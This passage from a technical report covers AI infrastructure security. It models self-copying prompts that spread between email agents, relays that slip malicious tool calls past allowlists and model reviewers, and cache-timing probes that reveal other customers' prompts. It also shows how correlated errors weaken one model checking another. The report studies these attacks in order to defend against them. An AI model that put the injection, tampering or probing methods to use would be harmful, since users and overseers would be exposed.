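Automatic updates pose a similar problem for libraries. They can deliver an attacker's code or an honest mistake as quickly as a repair. Between 4 and 10 July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM interfered with the reuse of already processed text when Claude Code reached its model through Amazon Bedrock. The answers stayed correct, but LiteLLM found that daily spending had doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the fault.

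### Prompts that copy themselves

An agent that reads and sends messages can spread an attack without any malware. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it processes as text, and it sometimes follows instructions that a stranger has hidden in the material. A *self-copying prompt* is text that makes an agent do something harmful and also copy the same text into its outgoing messages. An email assistant might include it in replies, which the recipients' assistants would then read.

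How far the prompt spreads depends on *R*, the average number of new agents that each affected agent causes to be affected. Epidemiologists use the same measure for diseases. If each affected agent writes to *c* agents that are still unaffected, and each of those follows the prompt with probability *p*, then

*R* = *c* × *p*.

Starting from one agent, the expected number of newly affected agents is *R* in the first round, *R*² in the second and *R*³ in the third. If *R* is below one, each round is on average smaller than the last and the spread dies out. The expected total, including the first agent, is

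1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

Suppose all the agents use the same model, each writes to 20 others, and 4% of the recipients follow the prompt. Then *R* is 0.8 and the prompt affects five agents on average. If an update to the shared model raises that share to 6%, *R* becomes 1.2. The expected number of new cases in the twentieth round alone would then be 38, and growth would continue until unaffected agents became scarce.

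Even when *R* is 1.2, the prompt dies out by chance in about two cases out of three, usually within a few rounds. A tester who releases one harmless prompt and sees it disappear has therefore learned little. Testers can learn more by estimating *c* from message logs and *p* from many trials on isolated copies of the agents.

The calculation should also use the average number of contacts among the agents that the prompt reaches. Suppose nine agents in ten have 10 contacts and the tenth has 110, so the average across all agents is still 20. The well-connected agents account for 55% of all contacts. If messages travel in both directions, a message sent to a randomly chosen contact reaches a well-connected agent 55% of the time, and the recipient has on average 0.55 × 110 + 0.45 × 10 = 65 contacts. With *p* at 4%, *R* is about 2.6, compared with 0.8 using the simple average of 20 contacts.

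An outbreak dies out if a defence stops more than 1 − 1/*R* of the copies, which is 17% if *R* is 1.2 and about 62% if it is 2.6. A filter that blocks 20% of copies when *R* is 1.2 is just above the threshold. It reduces *R* to 0.96, but each outbreak still affects 25 agents on average. Requiring a person to approve messages from the best-connected agents may reduce the spread more than a slightly better filter everywhere. An hourly limit on messages slows the spread, but it lowers *R* only if someone cleans up an affected agent before it has written to all its contacts.

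### What each check leaves open

*Pinning* a version means telling the installer to use only that version. LiteLLM's official relay image escaped the malware in March because it pinned the versions of its components. But a version label is not enough, because labels can be altered, as Trivy's were. PyPI recommends a lock file that records each package's checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed.

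A pinned version can become dangerous as it ages. Crosley reports a flaw that let any logged-in user of a LiteLLM relay make it send its provider credentials to a destination the user chose. The flaw affected every final release published before 9 August 2026, including those that LiteLLM had checked and declared clean after the March attack.

PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. Three days would have been more than enough in March. But waiting works only if someone else finds the malware during that time, and urgent fixes have to be exempt.

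LiteLLM introduced signed releases and short-lived credentials, which address the way the March attackers published their malware. A signature lets users check that a release came from the project's own pipeline, and a short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it. On 21 October an attacker still published another malicious version, 1.107.0, which the company's own pipeline built and signed.

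In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace this second attack to a key that a LiteLLM configuration file had exposed in May. LiteLLM removed the file and decided to revoke the key, but never did. In October the attacker used the key to enter an internal tool and found a credential that gave full control over the company's code repositories. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker held the credentials of two engineers.

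The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes, and this time the relay images contained it too. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could reach. Checking the signature would not have helped, because a signature shows where a release came from, and this one came from LiteLLM. Short-lived publishing credentials did not help either, because the attacker controlled the system that issued the release.

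Attested hardware can restrain a relay's operator, while pinning and signatures protect only the relay's software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a relay that handles messages inside an *enclave*, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware calculates and signs a fingerprint of the code in the enclave. The customer's software sends the request only if this fingerprint matches the one it expects. Account selection and billing stay outside the enclave, where the operator can manage them without seeing any messages.

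AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues describe and added about six milliseconds to each request. The fingerprint proves which code is running, but somebody still has to check that the code is harmless. The code that customers must trust is only 851 lines long, and when the researchers planted ten faults in it, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, choose the account that serves a request, or make requests fail. AEGIS's protection also depends on the provider being honest and on nobody being able to extract secrets from the enclave by physical means or by observing the processor's behavior.

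Liu and colleagues propose that providers instead sign their answers. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and a number chosen by the customer for that request, so a relay could not alter an answer or reuse an old one unnoticed. The researchers found no major provider that signs tool calls. The relay could still read everything, including passwords in a prompt. Signing also would not help if the model itself had followed a malicious instruction, because the provider would sign the harmful tool call like any other.

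Without waiting for providers, customers can limit what agents do. One method is an *allowlist*, which lets commands contact only approved internet domains and install only approved packages. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an allowlist blocked every attack and only 1% of harmless commands. It blocked none of the attacks when they assumed the attacker knew about the allowlist and hosted the malicious code on an approved domain.

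An allowlist was much less effective in the coding-agent experiments, probably because the attacks included faulty code and altered files that involve no suspicious domain or package. In the same experiments, separate models reviewed each command over a direct connection that bypassed the relay. The table shows the percentage of malicious calls blocked for each method of insertion. It includes the two reviewers that did best when the relay replaced the whole answer.

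| Check | Answer replaced | Call appended | Explanation rewritten | Call blended in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9 | 44.1 | 31.1 | 30.8 |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 39.8 |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |

The reviewer Qwen3.6-Plus blocked about half of even the well-disguised malicious calls, but 15% to 20% of the calls it blocked were harmless. Another reviewer, Kimi-2.7 Code, blocked more harmless calls than malicious ones under two of the four methods. Programmers who have to overrule a reviewer that often may well switch it off.

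Since these checks miss so much, limiting what an agent can reach reduces the damage when one fails. For example, a malicious command run in a sandbox that holds no passwords has little to steal. A log of requests, answers and the relay that handled them also helps, provided it is stored where the relay's operator cannot alter it. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident the owner can use it to work out which sessions passed through a bad relay and which credentials to replace. The log that Liu and colleagues tested needs about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, or about 1.3 gigabytes for a million entries.

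## Testing whether customers of one service are isolated from each other

Customers of one model can affect each other even if every library and relay on the path is trustworthy, because the same inference server processes their requests. To test whether the server isolates customers from each other, an assessor first needs to know how it handles a request.

### How an inference server handles many requests at once

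In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) divide the work on a request into two stages. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In *decode*, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. For every token it processes, the model calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it needs again for each later token. The KV (key-value) cache stores these intermediate results.

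The server can also keep these numbers after a request has finished and reuse them for another request that starts with the same text, which is called *prefix caching*. A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so the two texts must match from the first token. The server vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a code calculated from its tokens and the label of the block before it. For a new request, vLLM looks up the labels in order and stops at the first one it cannot find. Two prompts that start with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions can share 125 blocks, but they share none if they differ in the fifth token.

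*Scheduling* decides which requests the server works on next. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reviews the code and documentation of the mainstream servers and finds that they all work in steps. In each step, the server processes a *batch* of requests up to a fixed budget of tokens, often 2,048. vLLM fills this budget first with answers in progress, which take one token each, then with an unfinished prompt, and then with new requests in order of arrival.

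Suppose 48 customers are receiving answers when another customer sends a prompt of 3,000 tokens. The next step processes 48 tokens for the answers and the first 2,000 tokens of the new prompt. The step after that processes the remaining 1,000, and everyone further back in the queue waits for them.

Customers share a memory, a queue and the program that runs the model. An assessor has to check that one customer's requests do not change another's answers, stop another from getting answers, or reveal what another has sent.

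### Finding corrupted answers and blocked customers

Zhao and colleagues used a *fuzzer* called GRIEF to find their cases of interference. Fuzzers test software by generating large numbers of inputs, altering the ones that cause unusual behaviour, and trying again. Most alter a single file or message, but GRIEF alters a timed list of events, which specifies when valid requests are sent and whether the sender later cancels them or disconnects.

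GRIEF can add, remove, change or reschedule events, and join pieces of different lists. For example, it can join a piece that fills the cache to one that then puts the server under heavy load. It also tracks which requests contain the same prompt, so it can send identical text under different conditions and rule out the text as the cause of any difference in the answers.

After each run, GRIEF looks for crashes, stalls, long delays, corrupted answers and memory that the server has not released. Many of these anomalies are noise, so it replays the suspicious lists under controlled conditions, with the model set to choose its most probable token every time. If the new answer differs from the original, GRIEF finds the first token at which they part. It dismisses the case if the original token was among the most probable candidates in the replay and

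log *P*(replayed token) − log *P*(original token) < *ε*,

where *P* is the probability in the replay and *ε* is a small tolerance. Suppose the original answer has "63" where the replay has "87". If the replay gave these tokens probabilities of 48% and 49%, a rounding difference could have tipped the choice. If it gave "63" only 0.1%, rounding is an unlikely explanation and GRIEF keeps the case. Where the server reports what happens to its cache, GRIEF can also check whether a block went to the wrong request. It reports such a fault only if the fault recurs in at least two thirds of the reruns.

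Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of vLLM and SGLang. They report 15 suspected vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed 10, and two received CVE numbers (entries in a public catalogue of software flaws). Their summary table lists only 13, of which seven corrupt data or break isolation, four cause severe delays, and two crash or freeze the server. The table includes all 10 confirmed cases, so the other two are presumably unconfirmed.

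One of the delay faults let a single customer deprive eight others of almost all service on vLLM. Before the test, the eight customers' median wait for the first token of an answer was 12.1 milliseconds. The first customer then sent valid requests one after another for 47 minutes, never more than one at a time. During that period, only 16 of the other customers' requests received a first token, compared with 3,618 in the period before it, and the median wait for those 16 was 18.8 seconds. Zhao and colleagues give the increase as 1,361-fold, although these two medians imply about 1,550-fold. Both figures leave out the requests that never received a token. The server reported no error, and waiting times returned to normal when the first customer stopped.

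The disruptive requests added work for the CPU that runs vLLM's central loop, and the operating system kept suspending that loop. The GPU, which does the model's calculations, sat idle during those pauses, so a fairer queue would not have helped.

The fuzzing and the delay measurements used a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is very small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues reasonably argue that a small model on fast hardware rules out simple overload as the cause. But the multiple probably doesn't apply to larger models, because each step takes longer and the same extra work on the ordinary processor makes up a smaller part of the wait.

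GRIEF found a crash in SGLang even faster, after about two minutes and fewer than 200 lists. The fault needed 53 events in which requests for the basic model and for two adapters arrived close together while the cache was nearly full. The server accepted each kind of request when sent alone. It also kept answering for a while after the combination that caused the crash, so its log looked normal until just before it failed. An engineer with only the log would have had trouble finding the cause, but GRIEF's list crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds.

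### A disputed case of corrupted answers

To test whether a cache fault could change answers that people rely on, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, mathematical word problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits, then twice as many, then 15, for a total of 87. In all ten trials with the triggering request, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in fluent sentences.

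The researchers then replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts. The wrong answers did not change, so the fault did not carry the attacker's words into the answer, and the attacker could not choose what the wrong answer would be.

The CVE catalogue now lists the fault as disputed. According to GCVE (2026), the proposed patch did not fix it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-7141* quotes a third party who suggests a harmless explanation, that vLLM may have grouped the requests into batches of different shapes. The shape of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. Sun and Xiao note that vLLM 0.26, which is newer than the versions Zhao and colleagues tested, still lacks the software that would make results independent of the batch.

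The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Answers stayed correct alongside ordinary requests, which counts against the harmless explanation, but those requests may have produced batches of a different shape from the triggering ones. Both explanations are compatible with wrong answers that don't depend on the trigger's text. A better control would be a harmless request with the same length and timing as the trigger. Knowing the cause would help in choosing a repair and judging whether data crossed between customers. Either way, a stranger's request can give a customer a wrong answer, such as 63 instead of 87. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) rates the fault's severity as low, at 2.9 out of 10.

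A provider can run GRIEF on a copy of its own system, but a customer cannot responsibly run it against a live service, because a successful test would harm other customers. Like any fuzzer, GRIEF can find faults but cannot show that none remain.

### What a cache hit reveals

Prefix caching can reveal one customer's text to another even when the server works as designed. When the server finds the beginning of a prompt in its cache, called a *cache hit*, it skips the prefill for that part. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter model and a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds without a hit and 32.8 with one. If a customer sends a text for the first time and the answer starts that quickly, somebody else must have sent the same text recently. Providers keep cache entries for about five minutes to 24 hours.

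In the worst case, an attacker can recover a whole prompt by guessing it piece by piece. This is impractical for ordinary prose on a server with 16-token blocks, because a block drawn from a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has about 10<sup>83</sup> possible contents. But many applications send a fixed form with one variable field. If that field holds an eight-digit account number, it has only 100 million possible values, and an attacker who already has a number in mind can check with one request whether somebody has just asked about that account.

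Many providers use the cache only for prompts above a minimum length, such as 1,024 tokens. This gives little protection to coding agents, because their long public instructions come before the private part. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 sets of such instructions from three agents, all longer than 1,024 tokens.

Some providers state in each reply how many tokens came from the cache, partly because they charge less for them, so the attacker doesn't need to measure response times. Otherwise, the attacker has to rely on timing. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that cache hits stood out more with longer shared texts, larger models, slower hardware and less busy servers. On a busy server, the wait in the queue can hide the difference.

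Most large providers restrict who can share a cache. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI limits sharing to an organisation, Anthropic to a workspace, Microsoft's Azure to a subscription and Amazon Bedrock to an account. vLLM offers separate caches but doesn't use them by default. MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), the official record of the leak in vLLM, rates the leak's severity at only 2.6 out of 10. This general score cannot account for how sensitive the prompts on a particular server are.

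### Relays that merge their customers' identities

A provider can isolate customers from each other only if it can tell them apart. A relay often forwards all its customers' requests under its own account, so the provider treats those customers as one and lets them share a cache.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, and three providers behind it for cache sharing between accounts in November and December 2025. None of the three providers shared a cache between two accounts that contacted them directly, but all three did when the accounts used OpenRouter's default mode. At Groq, every test request that should have been new to the second account hit the cache, while at OpenAI only 4.8% did. Sharing stopped when each customer gave OpenRouter their own provider key.

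Sun, Cai and colleagues developed a test that an assessor can run with two accounts, A and B, and a long random text that nobody else could have sent:

| Request | Cached tokens if the accounts share | Cached tokens if they are separate |
|---|---|---|
| A sends the text | 0 | 0 |
| B sends the same text | many | 0 |
| A repeats the text | many | many |
| B sends a different random text | 0 | 0 |

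A's repeated request shows that the cache was working. Without it, a result of zero cached tokens for B could mean that the provider had stored nothing. The last request rules out the possibility that the service reports cached tokens for every request.

The researchers ran the test on five open-source relay programs, including LiteLLM and New API. None assigned each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers shared a provider account, all five programs allowed one customer to read the other's cache entries at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also examined 28 of the most used models on OpenRouter during one week of summer 2026. They found sharing between accounts for 12 of these models, which carried 33.7% of the 28 models' traffic. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and they did not test the other four, so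 12 is a minimum. The test did not measure how often anyone exploits the sharing.

On one route, Sun and colleagues also recovered eight consecutive words of a prompt they had planted. Each word was one of four known possibilities, so the experiment shows that an attacker can chain hits to recover several words in a row, but not that an attacker could read ordinary text, such as a letter, this way.

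A relay cannot always isolate its customers by opening more provider accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with 101 customers has to put at least two in the same workspace or pass on another identifier for each request's sender. But when the researchers connected two relays in a row, the second replaced the customer identity sent by the first, and the sharing returned. A test therefore covers only one route on one date, and an assessor has to repeat it for each route in the dependency map.

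### Separate caches, selective sharing and added delay

The most direct defence gives each customer a separate cache. The server mixes a secret value, called a *salt*, into the label of a prompt's first block. Each later label depends on the one before it, so the salt changes them all. Customers with different salts can therefore never reuse each other's cached entries. Calculating the salt takes about a millionth of a second.

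Isolating customers slows responses because they can no longer share cached work. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CACHEPRUNE* that, with a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the first token could take up to 14 times as long without sharing. This is an extreme case, because customers with separate caches can still reuse their own earlier text. Yan and Zhang found that isolation raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% for a model of 14 billion parameters under moderate load.

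*Selective sharing* tries to keep most of the benefit by separating only private text. KVGov, Addagada's system, can add the salt at the point where prompts begin to differ. All users of an application then share its standard instructions, while everything after them stays separate. Addagada estimates that this retains about 93% of the benefit. In the measurements above, a full hit saves 149.6 − 32.8 = 116.8 milliseconds. If 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens are shared instructions, the estimated wait is 41.2 milliseconds, so the retained share is

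(149.6 − 41.2) / 116.8 ≈ 93%.

Addagada extrapolated the 41.2-millisecond figure rather than measuring it. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate drops to 62.6%. The tests of the defence against attacks were also simulations.

KVGov requires someone to decide where the private part begins. CachePrune, built by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, uses automatic detectors to find names, account numbers and other sensitive details, and shares the rest, so any sensitive details the detectors miss remain exposed. In one collection of prompts, the detectors marked only 0.2% of the text as sensitive.

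CacheSolidarity lets the first customer who reuses another's text benefit from the cache, without judging the content, then marks the place and blocks others from reusing the cache past it. Pennas and colleagues measured up to 70% more reuse than with separate caches. They acknowledge that the system doesn't protect a secret in the very first block or stop an attacker whose first guess is right. In their tests on four collections of real prompts, a language model guessed the secret on the first try in 3.2% of cases on average. That average has little relevance when the attacker already has the text and only wants to know whether someone has sent it.

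*Added delay* leaves the cache shared but makes a hit look as slow as a miss. Mirage, Yan and Zhang's system, detects customers who try many continuations of a sensitive text. It delays their answers until nearly all genuine misses would have started, and delays the later tokens by the same amount so that they don't arrive in a burst. The graphics processor does other work in the meantime. Mirage made three published attacks little better than guessing. In its main configuration, it doesn't delay the first guess, so a single check of a known text still works. A provider can prevent this by delaying the first guess as well.

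### Where the saved time goes

Sun and Xiao raise a more general objection to hiding hits. The servers they studied never idle while work is waiting, so a server starts the next request sooner when a hit lets it skip some work. Every request already in the queue then finishes earlier by the full time saved. In one test on an otherwise idle server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

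An attacker can therefore ignore the answer to the request that tests the text and watch their own short requests waiting behind it. Delaying the answer to the test request doesn't help, because the short requests contain no suspicious text and their answers still arrive on time.

Sun and Xiao measure the leak by the attacker's *advantage*, which is the probability of saying "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of doing so when it is not. Guessing gives 0 and perfect knowledge gives 1. They replayed real traffic on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single test gave an advantage of at least 0.98. For a text of 1,024 tokens under the same load, timing only the tested answer gave an advantage of at most 0.19. Most earlier evaluations of defences looked only at that answer.

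This result contradicts part of what Addagada claims for KVGov. Text after the salt remains safe because no other customer can get a cache hit on it, so there is no saving to observe. But KVGov still shares the standard instructions, so an outsider who has a copy of them can check whether anyone is using them. Addagada considers this harmless because the instructions are the same for every user of the application. That holds for public templates, but a company may not want a competitor to confirm that a leaked prompt is genuine.

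KVGov can also add random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, but the advantage stayed at about 0.99 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more, and fell to 0.67 only for a 256-token hit. To bring it down to 0.1, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, which would add more time than the cache saves. CacheSolidarity also failed the test, with an advantage of about 0.98 on the first reuse. Its marks created a new leak, because they change how much of a later prompt hits the cache.

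Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but it would probably have the same weakness wherever it delays only answers to sensitive prompts, since the attacker's waiting requests can contain anything.

The attack has limits. With four servers behind a router that sends similar prompts to the same machine, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was 0.60 to 0.71. With a router that ignored the cache, it was 0.11 or less for a single test. With a 70-billion-parameter model at half capacity, the advantage was 0.44 to 0.46, mainly because the attacker's own requests pushed the text out of the cache. Sun and Xiao did not measure any commercial service.

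A high advantage also doesn't make every positive result reliable. The researchers put the false positive rate below 0.61%. If one candidate text in 100 is cached, at least 62% of the positive results are correct. If one in 1,000 is cached, that minimum drops to 14%. The method therefore suits an attacker with a few well-chosen candidates much better than one with a long list of guesses.

### A bound on benefit and leakage

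One might hope for a cleverer defence that gives customers the speed and attackers nothing. Sun and Xiao prove that this is impossible under fairly broad conditions. Let *ε* be the largest advantage that the provider permits, and let *k* be the number of other accounts that have sent a certain text. If a customer's benefit can vary over a range *R*, the average gain from their text is at most

*R* × *k* × *ε*.

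The proof works by replacing the text in the other accounts' requests with random text, one account at a time. An attacker tries to detect this kind of change, so by assumption each replacement alters what the customer can observe by at most *ε*. After *k* replacements, no other copy is left and the customer gains nothing from sharing, so the total change is at most *k* × *ε*. The customer can observe a shorter wait, so that benefit cannot exceed this limit either.

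Suppose a provider permits an advantage of 0.001 and counts any wait above one second as one second (*R*). If five other accounts use a text, a customer can gain at most 5 milliseconds on average from their copies. In Sun and Xiao's test, a hit of 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds. If 1,000 other accounts use the text, the limit rises to a full second and no longer restricts anything. The bound therefore matters most for text that few accounts share, such as a contract between two companies, and least for popular public instructions. It is an upper limit on the gain, and no known defence is guaranteed to reach it.

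If *ε* is zero, customers gain nothing from each other's text, and only the provider benefits, through idle time on its hardware. Sun and Xiao show that one server could achieve this in principle by releasing every answer at the time it would have been ready if all hits between customers had been misses. But the server can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so it must add a safety margin to every step that might contain a hit. On a fully loaded server with a possible hit in every step, the total of these margins would cancel the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds and would keep growing.

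The proof assumes that customers stay within their rate limits. It also assumes that the other accounts fix the length of their answers in advance and do not change later requests based on what the answers say, because such changes could reveal their text even without a cache. A third assumption is that the time a step takes may depend on the amount of text but not on its content. This excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the model, although the attack itself worked on one of them. The limit on the attacker's advantage has to hold in the worst case, including on an idle server. The bound does not depend on how the provider identifies its customers, so it still applies if the provider gets better at detecting suspicious accounts.

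### Separating caches by trust domain

Sun and Xiao advise providers that need isolation to use a separate salt for each *trust domain*, a group whose members may safely learn what the others have sent. A trust domain can be smaller than an account. Two clinics that buy the same booking assistant belong to different domains even if the software firm that sells it has only one account, but the receptionists of one clinic can usually share a salt.

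The provider cannot see the boundaries between customer domains, so the firm or relay that knows them has to send a separate key for each domain, and every later relay has to pass it on unchanged. Sun and colleagues tested such a key at a provider they do not name. It stopped reads between customers in all five trials, but the provider doesn't document it as a security guarantee. According to Fahey, OpenAI's similar setting only influences which server handles a request, so two customers can still share a cache. An assessor should therefore ask for a written guarantee and also run the test with two accounts.

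Separating customers need not be expensive if they share long public instructions. Sun and colleagues modelled a salt that begins after such instructions, as in KVGov, and estimated that it would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. Others could still detect that someone was using the instructions, but this matters little if the instructions are already public and thousands of customers send them. If the instructions are confidential, the salt has to start at the first token, and the customer has to pay for the lost reuse. Sun and Xiao suggest that providers offer wider sharing only as an explicit option, disclose the leak, and avoid advertising that the cache hides its hits.

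## Measuring whether different models make the same mistakes

A customer who distrusts a server shared with many others can switch to another provider and model. Switching ends any interference from the old server's other customers, but it achieves little if the new model gives the same wrong answers. *Correlated errors* are errors that different systems make on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. They can cause applications that share no supplier to fail together. They also weaken any check in which one model reviews another, such as the command reviews for coding agents, because the reviewer tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

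### Comparing wrong answers

The assessor gives all the models the same multiple-choice questions and marks their answers against a key. For each pair of models, the assessor takes the questions that both got wrong and counts how often their wrong answers match. If each question has four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones will match about one time in three. A higher rate suggests that the models' errors are related.

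Counting all matching answers, though simpler, mostly measures accuracy. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions, so they agree on at least that many.

Suppose two such models answer 1,000 questions with four options each. The table compares independent errors with strongly correlated ones.

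| Result | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 40 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 10 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |

Overall agreement rises only from 81.3% to 89%, but identical mistakes rise from 3 to 40. Among the questions both models get wrong, agreement rises from about 33% to 80%.

The assessor should also report how many questions both models get wrong, here 50 instead of 10. If a hospital uses two models to look for dangerous drug combinations, any combination that both models miss can harm a patient. Whether the wrong answers match matters more when software compares the models' answers, because different answers raise an alarm even if both are wrong.

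Goel and colleagues combine these effects in one score,

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The correlated pair in the table scores (0.89 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.41. Their full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so it can tell a near tie from a confident choice.

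### What the large comparisons found

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied the test to two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face, where random choices would match 12.7% of the time. On HELM, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

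On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A result like this can show an assessor where a dependency map may be missing a link.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of questions both got wrong on which they gave the same wrong answer was about 5 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on HELM. These estimates control for company and, on Hugging Face, architecture. Coming from the same company added 6.6 points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on HELM. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

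This doesn't prove that better models reason more alike. Some of their remaining "errors" may be errors in the answer key. If 2% of the key is wrong, those questions can account for at most 4% of the errors of a model that gets half the questions wrong, but up to 40% for a model that gets 5% wrong. Two perfect models would match on nearly all their supposed mistakes. Strong models may also fail mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong option. The regression compares pairs of models, not individual questions, so it cannot separate these explanations.

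Tempting wrong options clearly lead models to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Tieman and Markou (2026) allow for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They estimate how often each pair would agree by chance from how often the other models in their collection of 38 choose the same wrong answer to a question. Comparing a pair with this baseline shows whether the two models are more alike than models in general, which helps a buyer choose between them. But the baseline counts a mistake that every model makes as chance, so an assessor measuring total exposure should also report the raw number of shared errors.

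### Results from 2026

Newer models still make many of the same mistakes as each other. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of older tests and 0.38 on a harder one (independent errors would give 0).

The pattern also appears outside exam questions. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that labelled tweets. When at least one of two text-generating models mislabelled a tweet, both mislabelled it 52% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if their errors were unrelated. The overlap was smaller with RoBERTa, an older kind of model that classifies text without generating any, so a model of a different design may be a better check than another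 of the same kind.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error by only 5.3%, so faulty reference answers were not the main cause of the errors in that test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude on 46 difficult science questions, but one comparison included only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few for a statistically significant result.

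### Whether another company's model helps

How often two models fail together depends on how often each fails as well as on the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) set out the relation in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If the models' error rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, both are wrong with probability

*p* *q* + *r* √( *p* (1 − *p*) *q* (1 − *q*) ).

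If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, that rises to about 2.5%. It can never exceed 5%, because the better model is right the other 95% of the time.

Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower the joint error rate by about 0.65 percentage points. Switching suppliers could easily cancel this benefit if the new model is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they used the internal activity of 15 models to judge whether claims were true or false. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

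Tieman and Markou had more success by measuring how models write. They asked the 38 models the same open-ended questions and used file compression to compare the answers. Two answers that compress much better together than apart have a similar structure. They then chose groups of five models with dissimilar answers and had each group vote on the answers to exam questions. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models. The gain is modest, but the method needs no answer key and no access to the models' internals.

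Training data may limit how much models can differ. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyse how to train several models from one dataset so that they don't all fail on the same case. If each model gets a separate sample and has a 10% chance of being wrong about a particular case, the chance that three models all fail on it is 0.1³ = 0.1%, but this takes three times as much data. If the models share a sample that contains nobody from some rare group, all of them may misjudge that group, and retraining with different random settings cannot supply the missing information. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, but large text collections can have similar gaps.

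An assessor without an answer key can still find some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of these they both also accept the true one. The test then shows a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other four cases, in which both models accept only the false claim, so a low score doesn't show that two models are independent.

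### How far averaging can reduce error

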